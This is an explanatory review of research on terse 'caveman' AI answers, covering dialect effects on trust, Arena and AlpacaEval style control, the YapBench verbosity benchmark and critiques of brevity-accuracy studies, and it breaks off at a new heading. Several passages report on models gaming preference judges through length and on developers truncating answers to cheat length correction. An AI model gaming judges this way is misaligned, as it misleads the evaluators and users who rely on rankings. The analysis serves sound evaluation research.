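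The table shows how much better standard English did, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that the dialect or slang did better.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.245 |

Only the differences above 0.1 were statistically significant. The comparisons include only people who recognised the dialect or slang in the model's answers, about 400 in each group.

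African American English has its own grammar and is not an unpolished form of standard English. Some participants also objected that the model was stereotyping or mocking them, which doesn't apply to caveman answers. Others made more general comments about register, which people might well make about caveman answers too. They called the standard version "more professional and coherent", and one said the other version "sounds like a joke and not natural".

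Despite these objections, participants accepted only slightly fewer suggestions. Basoah and colleagues did not report reliance separately for right and wrong suggestions, so the drop could have made participants' judgments better or worse.

What users expect in a given setting probably matters too. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who tended to prefer mainstream English from language models in formal settings and were more open to African American English in informal ones. Setting might also affect how users judge a terse, unpolished answer, which could seem fine in a hobby project but careless in reply to a question about medication.

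### Style and formatting without errors

Style changes that introduce no errors may not affect decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality. Separately, for half of them, it adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values. The evidence and recommendation stayed the same.

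Participants noticed both the adapted arguments and the matched style. Adapting the arguments increased the share of participants who revised their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, but matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions. Neither change detectably affected trust. The experiment was probably too small to detect an effect on reliance as small as the one for African American English. It also did not test a deliberately unpolished style.

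Users say that tidy formatting reassures them. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), people used either SoftAIBot or ChatGPT to learn features of office software. Of the 16 who used SoftAIBot, 14 assumed it was correct because its answer was well formatted. One ChatGPT user kept trusting it after it described a menu option that didn't exist. Both assistants wrote clear, well-organised answers, so these observations don't show that people would have been more critical of messy ones.

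*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), a survey experiment with 606 people, presented text in a ChatGPT-style window, on a Wikipedia-style page or as raw text. Participants found it about equally credible in all three formats. This suggests that people may overestimate how much appearance affects them. But page layout is different from headings and numbered steps within an answer, and people's expectations of chatbots may have changed since 2023.

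### Understanding fragments

Terse answers can be hard to understand because telegraphic style leaves out small words that often show how the other words fit together. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, cite the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". It means that a squad helped the victim of a dog bite, but the missing function words make it seem that the squad helped a dog bite a victim.

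Missing grammar can also make technical answers ambiguous. To take an invented and extreme example, "Restart router update fail" could mean "restart the router if the update fails" or "restarting the router makes the update fail", which call for opposite actions. An experienced user could probably rule one of them out, but a beginner might not notice that there are two readings.

Second-language readers may find sentence fragments harder to understand because they have less practice supplying missing words, but they might benefit from short sentences and common words. The experiments on dialect and fonts did not test whether these readers understand fragments.

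Ordinary AI writing isn't always easy to read either. Clark and colleagues compared nine recent models with human writing in chats, coding sessions and essays. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often gave non-living subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as in "where this asymmetry bites". Most also used longer strings of nouns. Earlier research links these features to reading difficulty, but Clark and colleagues did not test human readers. The problem may be easing, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons.

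Clark and colleagues suspect that training models to pack more information into fewer tokens is partly to blame for terse, unpolished answers. To test this, they trained a small model to turn lists of facts about an event into English sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to leave out optional words such as "that". When nothing in training kept it close to its original wording, it chose the shorter form over 98% of the time in the two "that" constructions it was trained on, even with the lightest penalty. It also began to drop "that" in constructions it was not trained on. People include or omit "that" depending on the context, and are more likely to keep it when the words that follow are hard to predict.

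Text can be made easier to understand without being made terse. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) tested a system based on Google's Gemini that rewrote complex passages while trying to keep all of their information. Almost 5,000 people answered about 50,000 multiple-choice questions in total, and simplification improved their comprehension. However, gains in confidence were a poor guide to gains in comprehension, so asking users whether a terse, unpolished answer is clear wouldn't be enough to show that they have understood it.

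No randomised trial appears to have tested how telegraphic or caveman-style model output affects readers' comprehension or reliance, so it is unknown whether such answers make readers more careful, more suspicious or neither.

Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could take a set of right and wrong answers, write each one in both standard and telegraphic English with the same hedges and reasons, and assign the versions to readers at random. They could first ask readers what the answer tells them to do, and then whether they accept it. The participants should include beginners, second-language readers, and people who chose the telegraphic style themselves, since this last group knows why the grammar is missing and may not judge the answer less favorably for it.

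## Preference rankings that control for style

Most chatbots write at length by default, so users have to ask for terse output. This is partly because of how developers train and compare models. Both processes rely on people or models to judge which of two answers is better, and these judges tend to pick the longer one. Evaluators therefore estimate how models would rank if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. This adjustment is called style control.

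### How models became wordy

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on preferences. A judge, either a person or another model, compares two answers to the same question. Developers use many such comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how much a judge would like an answer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

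If the judges favour longer answers for any reason, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. The model being trained can then score higher by writing more, which is often easier than being right more often. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on this problem. Reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not help, and GPT-4 as a judge preferred longer answers to shorter ones of similar quality. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, can also make answers longer. Models sometimes also write more when they are uncertain, so preferences aren't the only cause of long answers.

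In October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model, which had no chat training, into a chatbot. Visitors then asked questions, saw two anonymous answers side by side and voted. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

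Commercial developers can get similar feedback from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and ranks models by visitors' votes. Arena's April 2026 policy lets a company test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results and conversation data to help improve them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises undisclosed private testing on the site. It also argues that companies with more access to the data can overfit their models to Arena, making them better at winning votes there but not better in general.

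### How the adjustment works

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired comparisons. Each model i has a strength β_i, and its chance of beating model j depends on the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference between the two answers:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

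Here x is the difference in length or formatting, and γ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If there are several features, such as length, headers and bold text, each has its own x and γ. A computer finds the strengths and γ values that together best fit all the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which amounts to setting every x to zero.

A hypothetical model wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival and always writes answers twice as long. Arena's method divides the difference in length by the sum of the lengths, so x = (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. In this example, γ is 0.9.

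1. A win rate of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405.
2. The length term accounts for 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 of this.
3. The remaining 0.105 is the difference in strength, and σ(0.105) is about 0.53.

At equal length, the model would therefore win about 53% of the time. Length accounts for roughly seven of the ten percentage points by which its win rate exceeds 50%.

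Votes between these two models alone could not produce that estimate, because if one always writes twice as much as the other, nobody can tell whether voters like its length or its content. The value of γ has to be estimated from other comparisons, including ones where a model writes more on one question than on another. The method then assumes that the wordier model's extra words sway voters as much as extra words do on average.

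### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known adjustment for a model judge dates from 2024 and applies to AlpacaEval. In this test, a model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a one-line instruction could change this score greatly. They asked models either to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information or to give as much detail as possible.

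| Win rate (%) | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers lost to its ordinary answers more than three-quarters of the time. The model had been told to keep all necessary information, so this is a heavy penalty for brevity.

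To get the adjusted figures, Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula with three parts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\bigl(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh(d) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h\bigr)$$

The first term is the difference in strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. The second term uses d, the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Its tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long matters less than going from short to long. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, h, because a model may do better on some kinds of task than on others. Setting d to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

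Brevity lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 27 points before the adjustment and by eight after it. The remaining eight points may reflect information missing from the concise answers, or a preference for length that the formula did not fully account for. Mixtral's adjusted scores barely changed with the instruction.

Adjusting AlpacaEval for length also raised its correlation with Arena's ranking of models from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet use style control, so its ranking still reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The closer match suggests that the model judge overvalued length compared with human voters, but it can't show that the adjusted scores were free of length bias.

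Correcting for length also creates a way to cheat. A developer could cut off its model's answers to questions the model handles badly. The model's losses would then coincide with short answers, and the correction would wrongly attribute them to length. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the formula attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

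AlpacaEval seems to be less important as a ranking in 2026, though researchers still use its instructions. Huang and colleagues chose 20 benchmarks, including three chat tests with model judges, but not AlpacaEval. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) used 250 AlpacaEval instructions as test questions for a different purpose.

### Arena's style control since 2024

LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, introduced style control in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a weight of 0.249 for length, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS had rescaled each difference to a standard deviation of 1, so these weights are not comparable with the 0.9 in the invented example. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had about 1.28 times the odds of winning, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise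 even match from 50% to 56%.

The adjustment changed some models' rankings substantially. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the formula. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, but answers with a neutral tone won only 41% of comparisons with positive answers and 36% with very positive ones. These win rates are not adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer, so they may overstate the effect of tone. Even so, a caveman answer would probably lose votes for being cold as well as short.

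Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without the adjustment. In August 2025, it made the unadjusted version the default for search because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, Arena added similar corrections for two other biases in votes from one part of the site, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. A competing ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

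The weights depend on who votes and which models compete. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes them as fairly stable between April and July 2025. In the much smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues, the weight for length was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second, while the weight for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the intervals are wide, and voters' preference for bold text may not have changed.

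Even with far more data, it is hard to separate the effects of features that occur together. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When they analysed headers alone, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with 22% higher odds of winning, compared with 9% when they included four other formatting features. For bold text, the figure fell from 27% to 19% when they included the other formatting features, and to 11% when they also included length and language.

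The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. A model's rank can therefore depend heavily on which features the evaluators count as style.

### When the extra words matter

An answer may be longer because it contains more information. The ordinary Wi-Fi answer mentions that the router could be too far away, which might be the real problem. A formula that counts tokens can't distinguish those words from a cheerful opening sentence. If people vote for longer answers partly because they are more complete, then γ includes some of the value of completeness. Setting x to zero removes that value from the score of a model that gives more complete answers.

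LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024 and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Zilinskas and colleagues first adjust for formatting but not length, for the same reason.

An adjusted rating also doesn't predict what happens when a user asks for a shorter answer. The 53% in the invented example holds only if the model's answers become shorter and keep everything else that voters like about them. Alyosify and colleagues found that "Be concise" shortened the answers of three small open models by 36 to 50%, but the models wrote different answers with less in them instead of deleting repetition. Such losses are easy to miss when answers are scored one at a time. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested other small restrictions, such as a ban on commas, in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They found a 3.5% drop in quality when a judge scored answers one at a time and a 23% drop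 when answers were compared side by side.

The chatbot whose answers grew from 61 tokens to 508 improved even with style control. Huang and colleagues compared it with NVIDIA's own chat version of the same base model, and at equal style the chatbot's expected win rate rose from about 23% to 45%. Its first answers may have been too short to be useful, in which case the voters were right to want more. The formula may also correct too little when one answer is many times longer than the other. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

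### Preferred answers and correct answers

Even if style control worked perfectly and removed only padding, the ranking would still measure which answers people prefer. A vote doesn't show whether the answer was true or whether the voter would have acted on it. Arena's voters also choose between two answers, while most chatbot users see one and have to decide whether to accept it. Their votes therefore can't be used to calculate how often users accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which the formula for U requires. Since longer explanations make readers more confident without making them better at judging whether an answer is right, a preference for length could easily reward wrong answers.

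Model judges can also favor longer answers over correct ones. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment in which models answered arithmetic questions that already contained the answers. The models often added needless calculations and sometimes introduced errors. GPT-4, acting as the judge, consistently preferred the long answers, even when only the short one was right.

Human votes are somewhat related to ability. Across the ten chatbots in the first round of RSI Arena, progress on 12 capability benchmarks correlated with style-controlled ratings (0.73), although the chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth with voters. Once the agents had trained on the votes, changes in benchmark results had no clear relation to changes in ratings (a correlation of −0.19). Ten chatbots are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the results show that a chatbot can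 become more popular without doing better on tests.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting for style brings rankings closer to outside measures of capability, and found no evidence that it does. They recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. This seems sensible because a large gap between a model's two positions indicates that its rating depends on style, though neither position measures how often the model is right.

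### Counting excess characters

YapBench, a benchmark Borisov and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures wordiness without using preference ratings. It has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact and 118 for one line of code. The other 60 are empty or vague, such as "it doesn't work", and need only a brief acknowledgement or a request for more information.

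For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still clear and sufficient. A model's score is the number of characters it adds:

$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

Here L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of the shortest sufficient one. The researchers take the median score for each kind of prompt and average the three medians, so lower numbers mean less excess text. These are four of the 76 models they tested:

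| Median extra characters | Vague prompts | Facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, and all of these models are now old. The differences between columns are more informative. Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing to code answers and a short paragraph to factual ones, while GPT-5.2 wrote the most when it had the least information to work with. The same instruction to be brief might therefore remove very different things from different models.

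Some of the excess length is what this reference calls polish. The shortest sufficient answer to "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" is "Jupiter". Replying "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." adds 43 characters, which is close to GPT-5.2's median excess for facts. A model with that much excess has answered in a complete sentence instead of a word, and few readers would mind.

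YapBench measures excess length, not correctness, so the wrong answer "Mars" would get a perfect score of zero. Borisov and colleagues didn't check correctness because they chose factual and coding prompts that nearly any chatbot can answer. That is reasonable for easy questions, but a low score isn't evidence that a model stays accurate when it answers harder questions briefly.

### Who sets the default style

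Developers can let users choose how long answers are. Some models have a verbosity setting, separate from the reasoning setting, and users can ask any chatbot to be brief. But most people probably never change the default style, which preference training has shaped.

A company can also choose the system prompt for its model on Arena, so the style that earned the model its votes may differ from the style users get in the company's own products.

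In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and removed much of the specific style guidance. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised document treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that user values, which supports following a request for terse answers. When a user makes no such request, the model has to judge how much to write. If it learned to do so partly from comparisons in which the longer answer usually won, fewer written rules could lead to longer answers, unless the developer corrects for length during training.

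## Short answers and correctness

If preference training has made models wordier than they need to be, the extra words might also cause mistakes, and brevity would then make answers more accurate. In May 2026, the Caveman project page made this argument under the heading "Science back caveman up". It concluded that "Sometimes less word = more correct", citing a finding that large models gained 26 percentage points on certain benchmarks when they had to be brief.

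### What the 26 points cover

The figure comes from Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU-STEM (the science and mathematics part of MMLU). The models, all now old, had between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the usual measure of a model's size.

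The brevity experiment used only a small part of this material:

1. For each problem, Hakim compared the average accuracy of the small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with that of the large ones (70 billion or more).
2. The small models did better by more than five points on 115 problems, or 7.7% of the total.
3. Three small and four large models then answered these 115 problems again, with three different prompts.

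The ordinary prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt allowed 50 words for mathematics, 10 words for questions about a passage, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. A third prompt allowed only the answer.

| Accuracy on the 115 problems | Ordinary prompt | Brief | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |

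The large models gained 26 points when given the brief prompt instead of the ordinary one. Both groups did worse when they could give only the answer than when they could add a few words, so a little working seems to help. The large models still did better giving only the answer than they did with the ordinary prompt.

Even at face value, a gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems adds little to accuracy on the whole set:

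$$26.3 \times \frac{115}{1485} \approx 2.0$$

Hakim did not test how brevity affects the other 1,370 problems. If it has no effect on them, the overall gain is two points. A loss of only 2.2 points on them would cancel that gain.

### Retesting the failures

The two-point gain is probably an overestimate, because Hakim chose the 115 problems because the large models had done poorly on them. Almost any change of prompt tends to improve results on questions selected this way.

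Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right with each of two prompts, and its mistakes with one are unrelated to its mistakes with the other.

| | Right with prompt B | Wrong with prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with prompt A | 640 | 160 |
| Wrong with prompt A | 160 | 40 |

Someone who tests prompt B only on the 200 questions the model got wrong with prompt A will see accuracy rise from 0% to 80%. They won't see the 160 questions the model got right with prompt A but gets wrong with prompt B. This is called regression to the mean. In practice, a model's mistakes overlap a lot between prompts, so the rise would be smaller but still misleading.

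Hakim included a control condition, but it reused the prompts that had produced the failures. The models always picked the most likely next token, which makes their output nearly repeatable, so the control mostly reproduced the old mistakes. Only the new prompts had a real chance of producing different answers.

Hakim argues that brevity must have corrected a fault specific to large models, because it helped them greatly and hardly affected the small ones. The choice of problems could produce the same pattern. The large models started at 40% accuracy and had room to improve, while the small ones started at 84% and had more room to get worse than to improve. The small models' results could also have changed less because the brief prompt shortened their answers by only 15%, compared with 60% for the large models.

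The choice of models is also a problem. Hakim picked the large ones partly because they strongly tended to overcomplicate their answers, and acknowledges that the reported narrowing of the gap between large and small models is therefore an upper bound. The claim that brevity "reversed" the ranking of large and small models rests on even less evidence, 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM.

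It's still plausible that length sometimes causes errors, as in the arithmetic experiment that Borisov and colleagues describe, but Hakim's own evidence for this is weak. In a hand check of 100 wrong answers from large models, the most common kind was long and badly reasoned, but that doesn't show that length caused the mistakes. Answers to the 115 problems were significantly longer than answers to other problems in only one of the five sets, BoolQ, which is also the only set where the brief prompt failed to narrow the gap.

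### The same question sets, without the selection

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, provide a better test of the claim. They used the same five sets but did not pick out questions that models had failed, which gave them 11,465 questions for each of eight models. They also varied how much language the models could use. On the project page, Adeyemi and colleagues illustrate the five levels with a sum about a farmer who has 16 eggs, uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each:

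| Level | What the model may write | Part of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | Step-by-step reasoning in grammatical English | "That leaves 16 - 7 = 9 eggs to sell." |
| Telegraphic | No articles, prepositions or conjunctions | "Remainder 16 - 7 = 9." |
| Keywords | Nouns, main verbs and numbers | "Remaining: 9" |
| Noun phrases | No verbs | "Remainder: 9" |
| 15 tokens | Little more than the answer | "Answer: 18" |

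The telegraphic level is the closest to a caveman prompt, though the model must still show each step. The next table gives accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K problems for five of the models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small open model, and the other four are commercial.

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Full sentences | Telegraphic | Keywords | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 38.5 |
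| GPT-5.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 69.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 90.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.4 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 23.8 |

(The paper's list of exact versions gives an August 2025 release of GPT-5 for the model it calls GPT-5.4, so that row may describe an older model.)

Telegraphic style did not make the commercial models less accurate here. GPT-4o gained four points, far fewer than 26. Qwen, the weakest of the five models, lost ten points with telegraphic style and far more at the stricter levels. The 15-token limit hurt every model's accuracy badly because it left no room to work through the arithmetic.

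Accuracy changed much less on questions with a one-word answer. On BoolQ and ARC-Easy, telegraphic style changed the commercial models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With only 15 tokens, all four models scored 0.6 to 3.2 points higher on BoolQ than with full sentences. Hakim suggested that brevity didn't narrow the gap on BoolQ because such questions need elaboration, but these results don't support that explanation.

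The shortest format wasn't always the least accurate. Haiku 4.5 answered 96.9% of ARC-Easy questions correctly in full sentences and 95.2% in 15 tokens, but only 48.9% when it had to avoid verbs. An unusual grammatical rule may therefore reduce accuracy more than a length limit does, although the low score could also mean that the grading program misjudged verbless answers.

Three of the four commercial models cost between 1.4 and 2.4 times less per question on average when they answered in telegraphic style. Most users would save less than this, because Adeyemi and colleagues compared telegraphic answers with answers to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. GPT-5.4 was cheaper in telegraphic style on only two of the five sets. The telegraphic instruction did not shorten its hidden reasoning, which users also pay for.

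Removing function words from the user's question is much riskier than telling the model to answer tersely. When the researchers also tested this, leaving the model free to answer normally, answers became less accurate and, for most of the commercial models, more expensive. GPT-5.4's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 90.5% to 56.1%, and its answers grew longer.

### Answers the grading program can't read

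In tests of this size, a program marks the answers. It searches the model's text for the final answer and counts the question as wrong if it can't find one. Short answers are easier to search, so asking for them can raise a model's score without making it any better at answering.

The clearest case is Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google. On MMLU-STEM, its accuracy rose from 36.5% in full sentences to 71.9% in telegraphic style, which the paper gives as a gain of 35.3 points. But the share of its answers that the program could read also rose, from 0.49 to 0.88. The recorded accuracy is

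$$\text{accuracy} = r \times s$$

where r is the share of answers the program can read and s is the share of those that are right. Dividing the recorded accuracy by r gives an s of about 0.74 for full sentences and 0.82 for telegraphic style. If s had stayed at 0.74, the rise in r alone would have taken the recorded accuracy to about 65%, which is 29 of the 35 points. Even the remaining six may not be a real improvement, because the program could read answers to a different mix of questions in the two conditions.

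GPT-4o shows the same effect. It appeared to gain 13.9 points on MMLU-STEM, while the share of answers the program could read rose by 16.8 points. Adeyemi and colleagues don't count such gains as better reasoning. They accept that terse answers beat full sentences only where the program could read at least 95% of the full-sentence answers. In their audit, 45 of 80 combinations of model, question set and condition fell below that threshold.

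Length limits may be one reason so many long answers were unreadable. The researchers capped output at 400 tokens for full sentences, 300 for telegraphic style, 200 for keywords, 150 for noun phrases and 20 for the shortest level. A model that reasons through a hard science question in full sentences could reach 400 tokens before stating its answer and so get no credit. The researchers checked for cut-off answers only in telegraphic style and for three models. In that style, 7.3% of Haiku 4.5's answers reached the cap, as did 0.9% of GPT-4o's and Qwen's. The caps probably didn't hurt telegraphic answers much, but they may have lowered the full-sentence scores that serve as the baseline.

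The same artefact may have inflated the 26 points. Hakim's ordinary prompt for multiple-choice problems contains the question and the word "Answer:", but no instruction to answer with a letter. The brief prompt includes that instruction, and the grading program searches for a letter. The table shows the small models' lead over the large ones, in points, on the selected problems.

| | Problems | Lead, ordinary prompt | Lead, brief prompt | Only the brief prompt asks for a letter |
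|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 | Yes |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 | Yes |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 | No |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 | No |

The lead shrank most in the three multiple-choice sets. It didn't shrink on BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already told models to answer with only "Yes" or "No". The brief prompt for BoolQ also asked for a reason, so its instructions allowed more words than the ordinary prompt did.

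Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This suggests that misreadings were rare across the 1,485 problems as a whole, but they could be more common among the 115. If the program misread the large models' answers to a problem, those models would appear to fail it, and Hakim's method would select it.

Selection and misread answers could together explain much of the 26-point gain. Some of the gain may be real, but results from the unselected questions suggest that brevity has little effect on strong models' accuracy as long as they can still show their steps.

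### Correct answers that no longer match

Adeyemi and colleagues also compared each terse answer with what the same model wrote in full sentences. Of all the telegraphic outputs from six models, 51.9% gave the correct answer but no longer matched the full text. (This leaves out two models whose ordinary answers were already short.)

The test is very strict, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Two texts match only if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. One BoolQ question is whether a Harry Potter attraction is a roller coaster. In full sentences, Qwen cites the passage's description of an indoor steel roller coaster at Universal Studios Florida and answers yes. In telegraphic style, it answers only "Yes." The short answer doesn't imply that the ride is steel or in Florida, so it fails the test, even though it doesn't contradict the longer one.

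A mismatch can therefore mean that the model left something out, put it differently or reasoned in another way, and the 51.9% figure doesn't separate these. Under a looser check, which tested only whether the output implied the correct answer, just 11.4% of outputs were correct but failed. The 51.9% figure also has no baseline, because the researchers did not measure how often two full-length answers to the same question fail to match.

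The researchers tried to rule out length as the cause by cutting each full answer down to the length of the terse one, and the mismatch rose to 80.4%. This test isn't very convincing, because the first few words of a long answer are often only the start of an argument, such as "To determine if this attraction is a roller coaster," which doesn't match "Yes."

The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the ride is a roller coaster, but someone who wants to check the answer no longer has the evidence from the passage. All five question sets have short, fixed answers, so these tests can't show how a terse model handles questions that need an answer with several parts or that contain a false premise.

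### Coding tasks

Coding assistants are where people actually use the caveman prompt, and two tests compared their work on the same tasks with and without it.

Cavaglione used SWE-bench Pro, a set of real problem reports from software projects, with automatic tests to check whether the model has fixed each fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 86 of 92 tasks without the prompt (93.5%) and 83 with it (90.2%). It solved 79 tasks both ways, seven only without the prompt, and four only with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, since 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly more than half the time (sign test, p = 0.55). But 92 tasks are too few to rule out real harm. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 10 percentage points worse to 4 points better.

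The prompt saved 14% of tokens on average, but the assistant wrote more with it on about a third of the tasks. In the worst case, its output doubled. After fixing the fault, it searched the rest of the program and edited a second file that needed no change, using 69 actions instead of 24. Cavaglione suggests that a model told to be terse may use the tokens it saves for extra exploration. He also found that only 3 of the 79 pairs of successful fixes were identical, and takes this as a sign that the prompt changes how the model works. However, each task ran only once per condition, and coding assistants often take a different route when they repeat a task with the same prompt, so the prompt may not explain either observation.

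JetBrains ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. On 82 tasks, the assistant scored higher with the caveman prompt on 8, lower on 10 and the same on 64 (p = 0.82). The average score was 0.311 with the prompt and 0.326 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier trial of ten tasks, the averages were 0.25 with the prompt and 0.38 without it, but the gap shrank as the company ran more tasks.

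Across the two tests, the caveman prompt did worse on 17 tasks and better on 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Caveman prompts could still reduce a coding assistant's accuracy slightly, but neither test supports the idea that they improve it.

This is roughly what we should expect, because the prompt shortens only the commentary, not the code. The results are therefore weaker evidence about questions that a model answers in prose, where the prompt changes most of the output.

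### Caveman or just "be brief"

A user who wants short answers could simply ask for them. The November 2026 version of Brussee's project page calls this "the real baseline" and reports a small comparison on ten programming questions, which Claude Opus 5.5 answered under four instructions:

| Instruction | Output tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 6,983 |
| "Answer concisely." | 4,334 |
| Caveman | 4,119 |
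| A stricter version of caveman | 2,693 |

The instruction "Answer concisely." reduced the output by 38%, and the full caveman rules reduced it by 41%. The rules add about 1,160 tokens to the model's input. On a one-off question, those input tokens cost more than the roughly 20 output tokens the rules save over the plain instruction, even if output tokens cost eight times as much as input tokens.

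This comparison counted tokens and did not check whether the answers were right. The same was true of an earlier version of the test, which pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman* (2026) describes. Tessl's *juliusbrussee/caveman* did assess quality, scoring answers to 38 programming requests against lists of required points. The average was 96% with the caveman prompt, about the same as without it. But the test didn't include a plain request for brevity, and it can't reveal much of a difference because models score almost full marks with or without the prompt.

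There is little sign that asking an AI for caveman grammar makes its answers more accurate than asking it to be concise. A request to be concise also leaves the AI room to express uncertainty.

### Reasoning first, answering second

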